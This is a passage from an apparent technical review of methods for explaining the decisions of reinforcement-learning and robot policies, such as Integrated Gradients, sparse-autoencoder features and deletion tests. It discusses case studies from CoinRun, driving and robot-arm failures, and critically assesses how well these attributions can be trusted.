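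In a later experiment on another CoinRun network, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024) trained a helper program to decide when a policy should hand over to an expert that had practised with moved coins. When the helper received the game image, it called the expert 11.4 percent of the time if the coin was present and never if it was absent. When it instead received the activations of the policy's second-to-last layer, it called the expert 6.1 percent of the time if the coin was present and 13.4 percent if it was absent, and the calls tended to come near ledges.

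Trinh and colleagues conclude that those activations do not represent the coin. If the same is true of Hilton's network, the coin detector in its third layer had little influence on the layers that choose the action. The evidence is indirect, though. The helper may have received information about the coin but relied on ledges because they were a good enough cue. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the same activations would be a more direct test.

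### What the training levels left undecided

On ordinary levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so the reward did not favour the first during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. After an accident, investigators should ask which signals always occurred together in training. For example, a delivery robot might train in buildings where every lift has a blue door, then later drive through a blue door into a stairwell. Attributions computed on recordings from those buildings could highlight the lift's control panel and still not show what the robot would do at a blue door without a panel. Showing that requires an observation with a blue door and no panel.

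It is hard to predict from general rules which signal an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour, 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects.

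Agents also continued to favour features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences significantly. A manufacturer that provides only the last set of training situations may therefore be withholding the ones that explain the behaviour.

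*RL Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes the question of whether the two CoinRun studies could be combined to predict the misgeneralization. A simple test in 2020 might have partly predicted it. Hilton and colleagues already had a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, and could have made the coin invisible on ordinary levels instead. If the policy had still reached the end of nearly every level, they would have known that it did not need to see the coin, however much the coin contributed to the value estimate.

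## Failures of robots, vehicles and other controllers

The CoinRun network received pixels, so Hilton and colleagues had to work out what each group of activations responded to. Many machines instead receive a short list of named measurements, such as pressures or joint angles. Official crash investigations have relied on logs and footage rather than attribution, so the evidence about attribution on such machines comes from research, most of it in simulators. Some of these studies use policies that learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Attribution works the same way on both kinds, but an imitation policy usually has no critic, so investigators can't look for drops in the critic's value estimates.

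### Integrated Gradients on lists of measurements

*Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management* (Małota, Koperek and Funika, 2023) applies Integrated Gradients (IG) to controllers that add and remove virtual machines in a simulated data centre. Some controllers were trained with deep Q-learning and others with an actor-critic method. Each receives seven numbers: the share of machines in use, two measures of processor use, two of memory use and two of waiting jobs.

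In one case, a Q-learning controller removed a large machine although the processors were busy, jobs were waiting and few machines were running. IG attributed the decision mostly to the two measures of processor use. Małota and colleagues consider the decision wrong, because a human operator would have done nothing or added machines.

The attribution shows which inputs to examine, but it doesn't explain the mistake. Małota and colleagues explained only the value of the chosen action, so processor use may have been credited for changing the value of every action rather than for favoring that one. Explaining the difference in value between removing a machine and doing nothing would settle this. They also don't state their baseline.

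Another explanation is that the controller may have learned exactly what it was rewarded for. In the published reward formula, each machine costs 0.2 dollars and each second of delay costs 0.00001 dollars, so removing one machine saves as much as avoiding 20,000 seconds of delay.

Controllers that did the same job relied on different inputs. In attributions averaged over hundreds of decisions, one Q-learning controller relied mainly on processor use and the share of machines in use, while an actor-critic controller with memory relied almost entirely on the share of machines in use. An investigator therefore can't use one controller's attributions to explain another's decision.

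Małota and colleagues checked the low attribution of one input, the measure of recently waiting jobs, by removing it and retraining the actor-critic controller. The retrained controller performed about as well as before. This shows that a controller can learn the task without that input, but not that the original controller ignored it, because the other measure of waiting jobs may have carried much the same information.

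Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, used IG on a larger scale. Their policies learned by reinforcement learning to move a simulated four-legged robot, and received 64 sensor inputs of nine types. Because a policy outputs several commands at once, they added up the sizes of an input's shares in all of them:

importance of input i = Σ_j |IG share of input i in command j|

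They used a baseline of zero and 25 points on the path, then subtracted the average importance and set negative results to zero. The final values have no signs and no longer add up to a change in output, so an investigator would have to check completeness before this step.

Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocities accounted for about 80 percent of the inputs' total importance. The ranking changed during a movement. When the robot got up after a fall, the direction of gravity mattered most while it turned over, and joint positions mattered most once it stood.

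The baseline is questionable for at least one of these inputs, the direction of gravity, which is a vector of length 1, so a vector of zeros does not correspond to any orientation of the robot. The ranking also leaves out a clock signal that sets the rhythm of the gait. When included, this signal accounted for 28 percent of the importance in trotting and 38 percent in bounding, more than any type of sensor. If a robot stumbled because it kept to its rhythm on uneven ground, an investigator who used only the sensor ranking would miss the cause.

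Yu, Yang and colleagues also trained new policies on only the highest-ranked inputs. These performed 94 to 99 percent as well as policies with all the inputs, while policies with only the low-ranked inputs reached 12 percent of the normal speed in trotting and 6 percent in bounding. The policies with fewer inputs also started training from carefully chosen poses, so the first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing inputs.

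Work on other robots has often used methods other than IG. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) includes a saliency map for a two-legged robot, whose policy relied most on its latest observations. *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (2025) notes that earlier drone studies used SHAP or Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) applies IG, but to a learned model that a robot uses for planning rather than to a policy.

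### What the names of inputs can and cannot tell

A pressure sensor always measures pressure, whereas a pixel may show a van at one timestep and the sky at the next. An investigator can therefore follow the sensor's share of the attribution through an episode or average it over many episodes. Engineers also know which readings are normal, so they can choose a realistic baseline and replace a suspect reading with one the sensor could have produced. With seven inputs, testing every combination of original and replaced readings takes only 128 forward passes.

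*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) recommends such tests for controllers of fast airflow, where the policy may have to respond to a moving shock wave. Silencing the sensor nearest the shock can show whether the policy tracks the shock or only a correlated signal. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tested a reinforcement-learning controller for industrial air compressors on hand-made observations, for instance by raising the forecast demand at different pressures. They combined these tests with SHAP and plain gradients, and found that pressure and forecast demand dominated the controller's decisions.

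An input's name shows where the signal comes from, but not how the policy uses it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a policy by deep Q-learning to steer a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. They used plain gradients of the highest action value to explain the policy. When the aircraft was near the zone, the gradients were steepest for the coordinates of the zone's centre, which they interpreted as attention to safety.

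However, the zone is always in the middle of the map. If it never moved during training, its coordinates were constant, and their slopes describe how the network would respond to a zone in a place where it never encountered one. If the baseline has the same coordinates, their IG attributions would be zero. Researchers could test whether the policy uses the coordinates by moving the zone and checking whether the aircraft still avoids it.

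Correlated sensors can make attributions misleading, even when all the sensors vary. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) trains a network to predict an agent's next observation and uses the network's gradients to identify the inputs that the agent's actions affect. Some inputs were distractors, which were correlated with the affected inputs but did not respond to the actions. About half the inputs the gradients selected were distractors. The network was not a policy, but the gradients of a policy trained on correlated sensors could mislead an investigator in the same way.

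### Explaining driving failures in order to retrain

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026), like CounterPlay, turns failed simulated drives into training material, but it first tries to diagnose each failure. The paper tests four driving policies. Two, DAVE-2 and TransFuser, learned by imitating recorded driving, and the paper does not present any of the four as trained by reinforcement learning.

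The explanations come from CRAFT, not IG. CRAFT splits a hidden layer's activations into recurring components (concepts), much like the groups in the CoinRun study, and shows where each one appears in the image. SPHINX combines the maps of the most important concepts into one heatmap, giving more weight to concepts that are more active. A highly active concept may have little effect on the steering, so the heatmap does not divide the steering command among the pixels as IG would.

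The program then scores every frame:

failure score = a × (share of the heatmap outside relevant regions) + b × (uncertainty of the commands) + c × (change in the commands since the last frame)

Relevant regions include the lane and nearby vehicles. The weights a, b and c are adjustable. The program measures uncertainty by running the policy several times with small random changes. It groups high-scoring frames into short sequences. A model that processes both images and text labels each sequence as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and writes a diagnosis. A language model turns the diagnosis into new driving scenarios, and the policy trains on those that pass checks of physics and traffic rules.

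In one failure, a car approached on the wrong side of the road. The policy kept the throttle slightly open and steered almost straight until the last frame examined, when it braked fully. The failure was diagnosed as hesitation, and the new scenarios called for earlier braking. The recorded commands alone show that the policy braked too late. The further claim that it gave too much weight to the road and buildings rests on the heatmap and would need its own test.

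After retraining, the policies completed many more of the test scenarios without an infraction. The table compares SPHINX with two methods that also use language models to write scenarios but do not diagnose the policy from its internal activations:

| Policy | Before | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
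| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

The gains are large, but it isn't clear that the explanations caused them. No experiment runs SPHINX without the heatmaps or with random ones. The critic also receives the images and the recorded commands, which alone may be enough for a good diagnosis. The test scenarios came from all three methods, so each method's policies faced some scenarios of the kind they had trained on.

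Do and colleagues tested whether the highlighted regions affected the steering by covering them in a sequence of 13 frames and running the policy again. The steering changed clearly in the early and middle frames. It hardly changed when they covered the same number of randomly placed patches instead.

The random patches are a useful control, but this is a single sequence, and patches that land on the sky are a weak comparison. Around the eighth keyframe, covering the highlighted regions made little difference. Do and colleagues suggest that the overall shape of the scene determined the turn there. Another possible reason is that the steering command was already about −1, presumably its limit, so a stronger preference for turning would not have shown in the command.

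Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, include the kind of control that SPHINX lacks. They studied cases where human drivers had taken over from robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou, and rebuilt some of these cases in a simulator. They tested a policy they had trained by reinforcement learning in the simulated cases, not the robotaxis' own software.

Their method looks for behaviour by other road users that the policy rarely encountered in training. A second network learns from the policy's training history how pedestrians and vehicles usually move. At each timestep, it generates 1,000 possible positions for each pedestrian and vehicle one second later. If the real position has a probability below 0.01 percent, the method classes the behaviour as unfamiliar, and the diagnosis starts at the first such moment. For example, it might flag the moment a pedestrian sped up when expected to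 yield. If nothing unfamiliar happened, the method attributes the failure to something other than the policy.

The policy then practised variations of the rebuilt cases. Zhou and colleagues compared their diagnosis with replaying the recordings unchanged and with choosing the starting moment at random:

| Training | Passed, person rushing across | Passed, car cutting in |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged recordings | 55% | 58% |
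| Random starting moment | 49% | 50% |
| Diagnosed starting moment | 82% | 81% |

The last two rows differ only in the starting moment, so comparing them gives good evidence that the diagnosis helped. Starting from the moment the driver took over brought almost no improvement, probably because the policy had made its mistake earlier. But the method identifies unusual events on the road, not the inputs the policy used, so it could miss a failure in which the policy ignored an ordinary pedestrian.

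### When a robot needs each input

Robot arms increasingly use vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) studied one such policy, OpenVLA-OFT, which learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. On 30 simulated tasks, the study used Shapley values rather than IG to divide the probability of success among four kinds of input: the fixed camera's view, the wrist camera's view, the robot's own position readings and the instruction.

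An input can matter while the arm reaches for an object and be useless afterwards. Kim and Park therefore divide a successful run into phases, placing the boundaries where the robot's movements change. For each component of the movement and each possible boundary, they compute

change = √(n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × |average before − average after|

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of timesteps before and after the boundary, and movements are measured in standard deviations. If the average movement shifts by 2 standard deviations between two stretches of 16 timesteps, the formula gives √8 × 2, or about 5.7, which exceeds the threshold of 5. The policy issues eight movements at a time, so the method moves each boundary to the nearest timestep at which the policy receives new inputs.

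One kind of input in one phase is a block. With five phases, there are 20 blocks. To find their shares, the program does the following:

1. Put the blocks in a random order and start with all of them replaced. Average images replace the camera views, average readings replace the position readings, and an empty text replaces the instruction.
2. Run the whole task from the beginning and record whether it succeeds.
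3. Restore the next block in the order and run the task again, until all the original inputs are back.
4. Credit each block with the change in success when it returned, and average over 128 random orders.

Every run produces new camera images, so replacing an input also affects the robot's later observations and actions. With 20 blocks, the procedure takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs per task, far fewer than exact Shapley values would need. Like SVERL, it explains the outcome, but it hides an input for a whole phase rather than in a single situation.

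The most important kind of input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks, which an average over the whole run would not show. In one group of tasks, for instance, the instruction was important early, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later.

Kim and Park then replaced the highest-ranked blocks and measured how much the success rate fell. On a summary measure of this loss, their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for ranking blocks by how much replacing them changed the next action and 0.28 for random rankings. Replaying a single decision was therefore a weaker guide to the outcome than continuing the replay. Replacing one block at a time and rerunning the task scored 0.78, which is not clearly worse than the full method. An investigator might try this first because it needs only one replacement condition per block.

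They also report that later inputs can make up for missing earlier ones. For some pairs of blocks, restoring the later block raised the success rate by an average of 0.025 when the earlier one was present and 0.082 when it was missing. Part of this difference comes from how they selected the pairs, because they chose ones for which restoring the later block helped more when the earlier one was missing. When they retested 38 of these pairs in new combinations, the effect persisted on average but was less consistent from pair to pair.

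The method starts from a successful run, and Kim and Park leave failures to future work. Applying it to failures takes more than changing the recording, because the shares add up to the success rate with all inputs minus the success rate with none. If the robot always fails from a given starting position, both rates may be zero, leaving no success to divide. An investigator could instead start from a similar successful run and replace its inputs, phase by phase, with those from the failed one.

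### Closing the gripper too early or misjudging the bowl

When a robot arm closes its gripper just short of a bowl, the policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper before treating the bowl as within reach. The two failures look identical on video. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIND, a method that uses the policy's internal activations to try to tell them apart. MIND was tested on three vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5, which learn mainly from demonstrations.

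MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few features:

x̂ = b + Σ_i α_i × u_i

Each u_i is a fixed direction, α_i is the strength of that feature at the moment, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ_i α_i

The first term makes the sum match the original activations. The second penalises active features, so most strengths are zero. For one set of OpenVLA tasks, about 50 of 16,384 features were active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature responds to only one thing, unlike a single neuron, which often responds to several unrelated things.

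To name the features, Ahmed and colleagues wrote a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", and used the simulator to label when each was true. A feature is named after a concept if the concept is true at least 90 percent of the time the feature fires, and the feature fires at least 5 percent of the time the concept is true. The name must pass the same test on new episodes.

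In the bowl example, MIND compares the features for "gripper closing next" and "gripper near the bowl". If only the first is active, the policy was about to close the gripper without representing the bowl as near, so MIND reports an early decision to close. If both were active while the gripper was still too far away, that would suggest a misjudged position.

This reasoning depends on what an inactive feature means. A feature can be named "gripper near the bowl" even if it is inactive 95 percent of the time the gripper is near. Several features can share a name, which reduces the problem, but their inactivity is weak evidence unless the investigator knows how often they fail to activate when they should. A more direct test would be to create a real misjudgement by shifting the bowl in the camera image, then check whether MIND's report changes.

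Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the policy acts through a feature by clamping it, or holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, they clamped features for 14 movements, such as moving up or turning. For 12 of these, the share of timesteps on which the robot moved in the named direction rose from 0–25 percent to 92–100 percent. Clamping other features to the same multiple of their maximum, or adding a random direction, raised this share by at most 8 percentage points. The 14 movements did not include closing the gripper, so this test does not confirm the feature that the bowl example relies on.

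In π0.5, clamping had the opposite effect. Holding the feature named for movement in the positive x direction at a high value reduced such movement from 36 to 6 percent of timesteps and pushed the arm the other way, even though the feature was reliably active before the movement. Shifting the activations along the gradient of the action instead raised the share from 38 to 88 percent. For this policy, the gradient was a better guide to what caused the movement than the feature's name, which only indicated what usually accompanied it.

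MIND also raises an alarm when an attempt is going wrong. For each named feature it records whether the feature is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods and how often it has switched on or off. In the basic version, the alarm score is a weighted sum of these numbers, z_j, so it splits exactly:

score − average successful score = Σ_j w_j × (z_j − average successful z_j)

IG would give the same shares if its baseline were the average successful frame, because the slopes w_j are constant. However, these shares explain the alarm, not the robot's action. In one failure, the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt had gone wrong. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 percent of the evidence, but the largest part, 32 percent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which does little to identify the cause.

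Ahmed and colleagues compared the alarm with one that used all the activations instead of the named features. The table gives the probability that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance:

| Policy | Tasks | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | spatial arrangements | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA | different objects | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA | different goals | 0.92 | 0.92 |
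| LingBot-VLA | lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA | pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5 | four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real robot | pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot | stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In the simulated π0.5 tasks, the named features caught 99 percent of failures, with false alarms in 3 percent of successful attempts, while using all activations caught 95 percent, with false alarms in 6 percent. That version used a decision tree instead of a weighted sum, so its score cannot be divided exactly among the features. The results on the real robot are compatible with chance. The operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so only 9 to 14 percent of the recorded frames showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66 percent for OpenVLA.

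Detecting a failure was much easier than identifying its type. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the record of active features, and Ahmed and colleagues compared its category with what the simulator showed. The category was right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule applied to the same record was right for 16. On the stove task with the real robot, the diagnosis was right for three of the eight failures that the researchers could score. It often confused failing to grasp the lid with grasping it but failing to place it correctly, because features for holding the lid fired briefly even when the robot's hand was empty.

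## Testing whether attributions are correct and useful

Ahmed and colleagues could score MIND's diagnoses because the simulator showed how each attempt had failed. Researchers rarely have a known correct answer to compare an attribution with, so they test attributions indirectly, by checking whether they predict how the policy responds to changes or whether people understand the policy better with them. These two tests can disagree, because a map that traces the outline of every object looks convincing regardless of what the network computed.

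### Three hypotheses about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that treated a highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on. Forty of these claims also inferred an explanation of the agent's behaviour.

The three claims with further experimental support show how little work such support can take. One team suspected that an agent playing Ms Pac-Man had memorized its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route. The agent left it there. In Space Invaders, the same team turned a triangular formation of enemy ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. The third claim was that an agent playing a submarine game had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Further games showed that it died mainly of suffocation.

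Atrey and colleagues' own three hypotheses were about agents they had trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They drew three kinds of map. Jacobian maps show the plain gradient, perturbation maps show how much the outputs change after blurring a small region, and object maps show how much they change after covering a whole object.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall so the ball can reach the top rows. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But it weakened when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore the original pattern, so the highlight evidently depended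 on where the tunnel was.

This result covers only the maps, not where the agent sends the ball. The agent might aim at tunnels only in the part of the wall where it had opened them during training, in which case the hypothesis would be true in ordinary games but not in those with a shifted tunnel. Counting how often the agent sends the ball into a shifted tunnel would show whether this is the case.

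Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character, so perhaps the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and played 50 games with each. All four alterations changed the reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 timesteps, usually because it died early, but the highlight on the score stayed much the same. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the highlight, with a dash for the one value the paper leaves out:

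| Displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Jacobian maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 timesteps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Replaced by a random number every 5–20 timesteps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of the object-map correlations insignificant, but they report p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values are probably too small, because neighbouring timesteps of a game resemble each other.

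The maps correctly highlighted the score as an input the agent depended on, since altering it changed how well the agent played. But they did not show how the agent used the score, or which alterations would harm its play most.

Enemies seemed to light up as they approached, which suggested the last hypothesis, that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance to each of five enemies over 1,000 frames, and also moved enemies closer or farther away. In the object maps, moving an enemy had almost no effect on its highlight, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. They also report no correlation for the perturbation maps, but in their data for the unaltered game, all five enemies had weak correlations in the expected direction, from −0.19 to −0.32. When they moved the enemies, only one still had a weak correlation. Something that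 varied with distance, such as the enemy's place on the board, may have produced the original pattern.

### How far this carries over to Integrated Gradients

None of these maps came from Integrated Gradients (IG), so the experiments don't show how IG would have done. The errors in Breakout and Amidar arose because people inferred a general rule from highlights in a few scenes. IG should be better than the plain gradient at finding saturated signals, but a better way of computing the highlights would not prevent people from making such inferences. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which covers IG, also rules out a general guarantee that these inferences will be correct.

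Direct evidence about IG comes from a study of a language model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews from GPT-2's internal features. They used several attribution methods to divide the classifier's output among 116 features, then strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

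IG, SHAP and gradient × input agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. But IG and SHAP reached a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and neither predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. Part of this gap may come from the design, because the attributions explained the classifier while the interventions changed GPT-2's own output. FlyHack found much closer agreement when the attribution matched the test. Still, an investigator should not treat agreement between IG and SHAP as confirmation of either.

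Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a phrase expressing a sentiment, the attributions ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, the attributions did so 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. This is a weakness in investigations, because the missing signal can be what mattered, as with the hidden buzzsaw in CoinRun.

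### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct attributions. Both assume that a map reflecting what a network learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In the first test, they replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

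Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without learning from data.

IG gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers. Its map of a bird still showed the bird after many layers were random, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions stayed similar. But when they ranked pixels by signed attributions, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 follow-up, also found that the correlation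 fell close to zero after randomizing just the last layer.

The formula explains the mixture. IG multiplies an average slope by the input's distance from the baseline, and that distance doesn't depend on the network. Suppose a network is a weighted sum of three pixels, which differ from the baseline by 10, 1 and 0:

| Pixel's difference from baseline | Trained weight | IG share | Random weight | IG share |
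|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.4 | −4 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The pixels rank in the same order for both networks by the absolute size of their shares, but in opposite orders when the signs are included. A heatmap that uses one colour for all large shares, positive or negative, would therefore look similar for the two networks.

An investigator can run this check on a driving policy in minutes by computing the same map for a copy of the policy with random weights. If that map also outlines the oncoming van, the outline in the original map doesn't show that the policy used the van. The investigator should also publish the signed attributions, because randomizing the weights changes them even when the outline remains.

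Passing the check proves little, because random noise would also pass if it changed with the weights. The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the check as well as the plain gradient did, and both highlighted the object that determined the label.

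Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the weight test to reinforcement learning in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained agents by deep Q-learning on four games and tested five perturbation methods, which alter the image and measure the response, on 1,000 states per game. They did not test IG. Most of the methods passed, but Noise Sensitivity, the perturbation method that Atrey and colleagues had used, depended little on the weights of the output layer, which most directly influences the action.

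Huber and colleagues traced the problem to its formula:

importance = ½ × Σ (change in each action's score)²

The sum covers every action, including those the agent did not take. In the earlier mountain-road example, glare added 3 to the scores for braking, keeping speed and swerving, so removing it gives an importance of ½ × (9 + 9 + 9) = 13.5. Removing the obstacle changes two scores by 2 and gives an importance of 4, so glare would dominate the map even though it had no effect on the action. Counting only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer, but it would not fix the glare example, because the braking score still changes by 3 for glare and 2 for the obstacle. Explaining the difference between two actions' scores would fix it, because glare adds the same amount to both.

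### Deletion and insertion

The most common numerical test checks whether the highlighted pixels affect the policy's choice of action. A deletion test removes pixels from the observation in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and records the probability of the original action after each step. An insertion test starts from a fully covered image and uncovers the pixels in the same order. The score for each is the area under the resulting probability curve. A good attribution map should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

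A deletion score depends on the policy as well as the map. The braking scores min(1, r + c), (r + c)/2 and ReLU(r + c − 1) all have IG shares of 0.5 each for the radar and camera. Deleting one signal and then the other gives the curve 1, 1, 0 for the first policy (area 0.75); 1, 0.5, 0 for the second (area 0.5); and 1, 0, 0 for the third (area 0.25). The areas differ even though the shares are the same and calculated exactly. Deletion scores can therefore compare two maps of the same decision, but they don't give a map an absolute grade.

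The score also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests with black and with random pixels as the cover. They measured both the value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and its advantage over the other actions. The results for Pac-Man include three of their methods and a map of random numbers:

| Output measured | Cover | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
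|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Value | Random pixels | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage | Black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage | Random pixels | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

Occlusion scored best for value under a black cover but scored worse than the random map under random pixels. The version in the table covered patches of the image with black. When Huber and colleagues switched it to grey, its score under random pixels rose to 2.98, and its scores under black fell to about the level of the random map. SARFA, which counts only effects specific to the chosen action, scored best for advantage under black. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map beat all the original methods for advantage under random pixels.

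These swings probably all occur because half-covered images are unlike anything the policy trained on. Covering pixels distorts the image, so the policy may be responding to the cover itself. Some of Huber and colleagues' agents gave strongly negative values to a completely covered screen, even though it showed no danger.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, a paper from the IJCAI conference in 2025, try to make the covered images less strange. Their method, VisionMask, trains a second network to draw a separate map m for each action, with values between 0 and 1. It then builds a masked frame:

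masked frame = m × frame + (1 − m) × fill

Training rewards maps for which the policy still chooses its original action when it sees only the highlighted parts of the frame. It also rewards maps that bring the policy closer to having no preference between actions when it sees only the parts left out. A penalty keeps the highlighted area small. Hidden parts are filled with the game's normal background, so an erased enemy looks more like an empty patch of road or sky.

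Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods, not including IG, in six games and simulators. VisionMask had the best insertion score in all six and the best deletion score in five. Its insertion score in Super Mario Bros was 67.6 percent, against 49.0 percent for the next best method, but in a highway simulator the gap was only 25.8 to 25.6 percent. VisionMask's training objective closely resembles the insertion test, which gave it an advantage.

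The choice of fill still affected the scores. In Super Mario Bros, filling with the background instead of black raised the insertion score from 51.7 to 67.5 percent (higher is better) and the deletion score from 16.8 to 20.4 percent (lower is better). An investigator could therefore make the attributions look better or worse on either score by choosing the fill. After an accident, it is safer to replace whole objects with realistic background, as Zuo and colleagues did in a few examples. When they erased a piranha plant that VisionMask had highlighted, the agent jumped right instead of moving left.

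### Comparing attributions with behaviour

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measure many maps instead of judging one. They add up the attribution on each object, such as the ball or the paddle, average the totals over a fixed set of 50 observations, and repeat this at intervals during training. Because the observations stay the same, any change in the totals must come from the network's weights, so this design also controls for maps that merely trace edges.

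They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, agents trained with two forms of Q-learning ended with about 60 percent of their attribution on the bricks, while agents trained with two actor-critic methods ended with about 20 percent. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and computed

relative change = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

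The result approached −1, a near-total failure, for the Q-learning agents and stayed around 0 for the others. Recolouring the score and the wall above the bricks, which had little attribution, hardly affected any of the agents. One of the Q-learning methods normally scored about as well as the actor-critic methods, so comparing their rewards would not have revealed this weakness.

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. Three other methods also gave the bricks heavy weight, but Beylier and colleagues did not try IG. Four algorithms are too few to show that attribution on an object generally predicts sensitivity to it. The actor-critic attributions also start from a layer that the policy shares with the value function. The change in behaviour is the convincing evidence, as it was in the CoinRun check that edited the weights.

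A second experiment used versions of Pong with two balls. In one version the second ball earned no reward, but it still received some attribution. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls, agents usually went for the ball with more attribution, and those trained with the worthless ball sometimes chased it. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference. An investigator who has saved copies of a policy from different stages of training could use the same method to find when it began to rely on a misleading signal.

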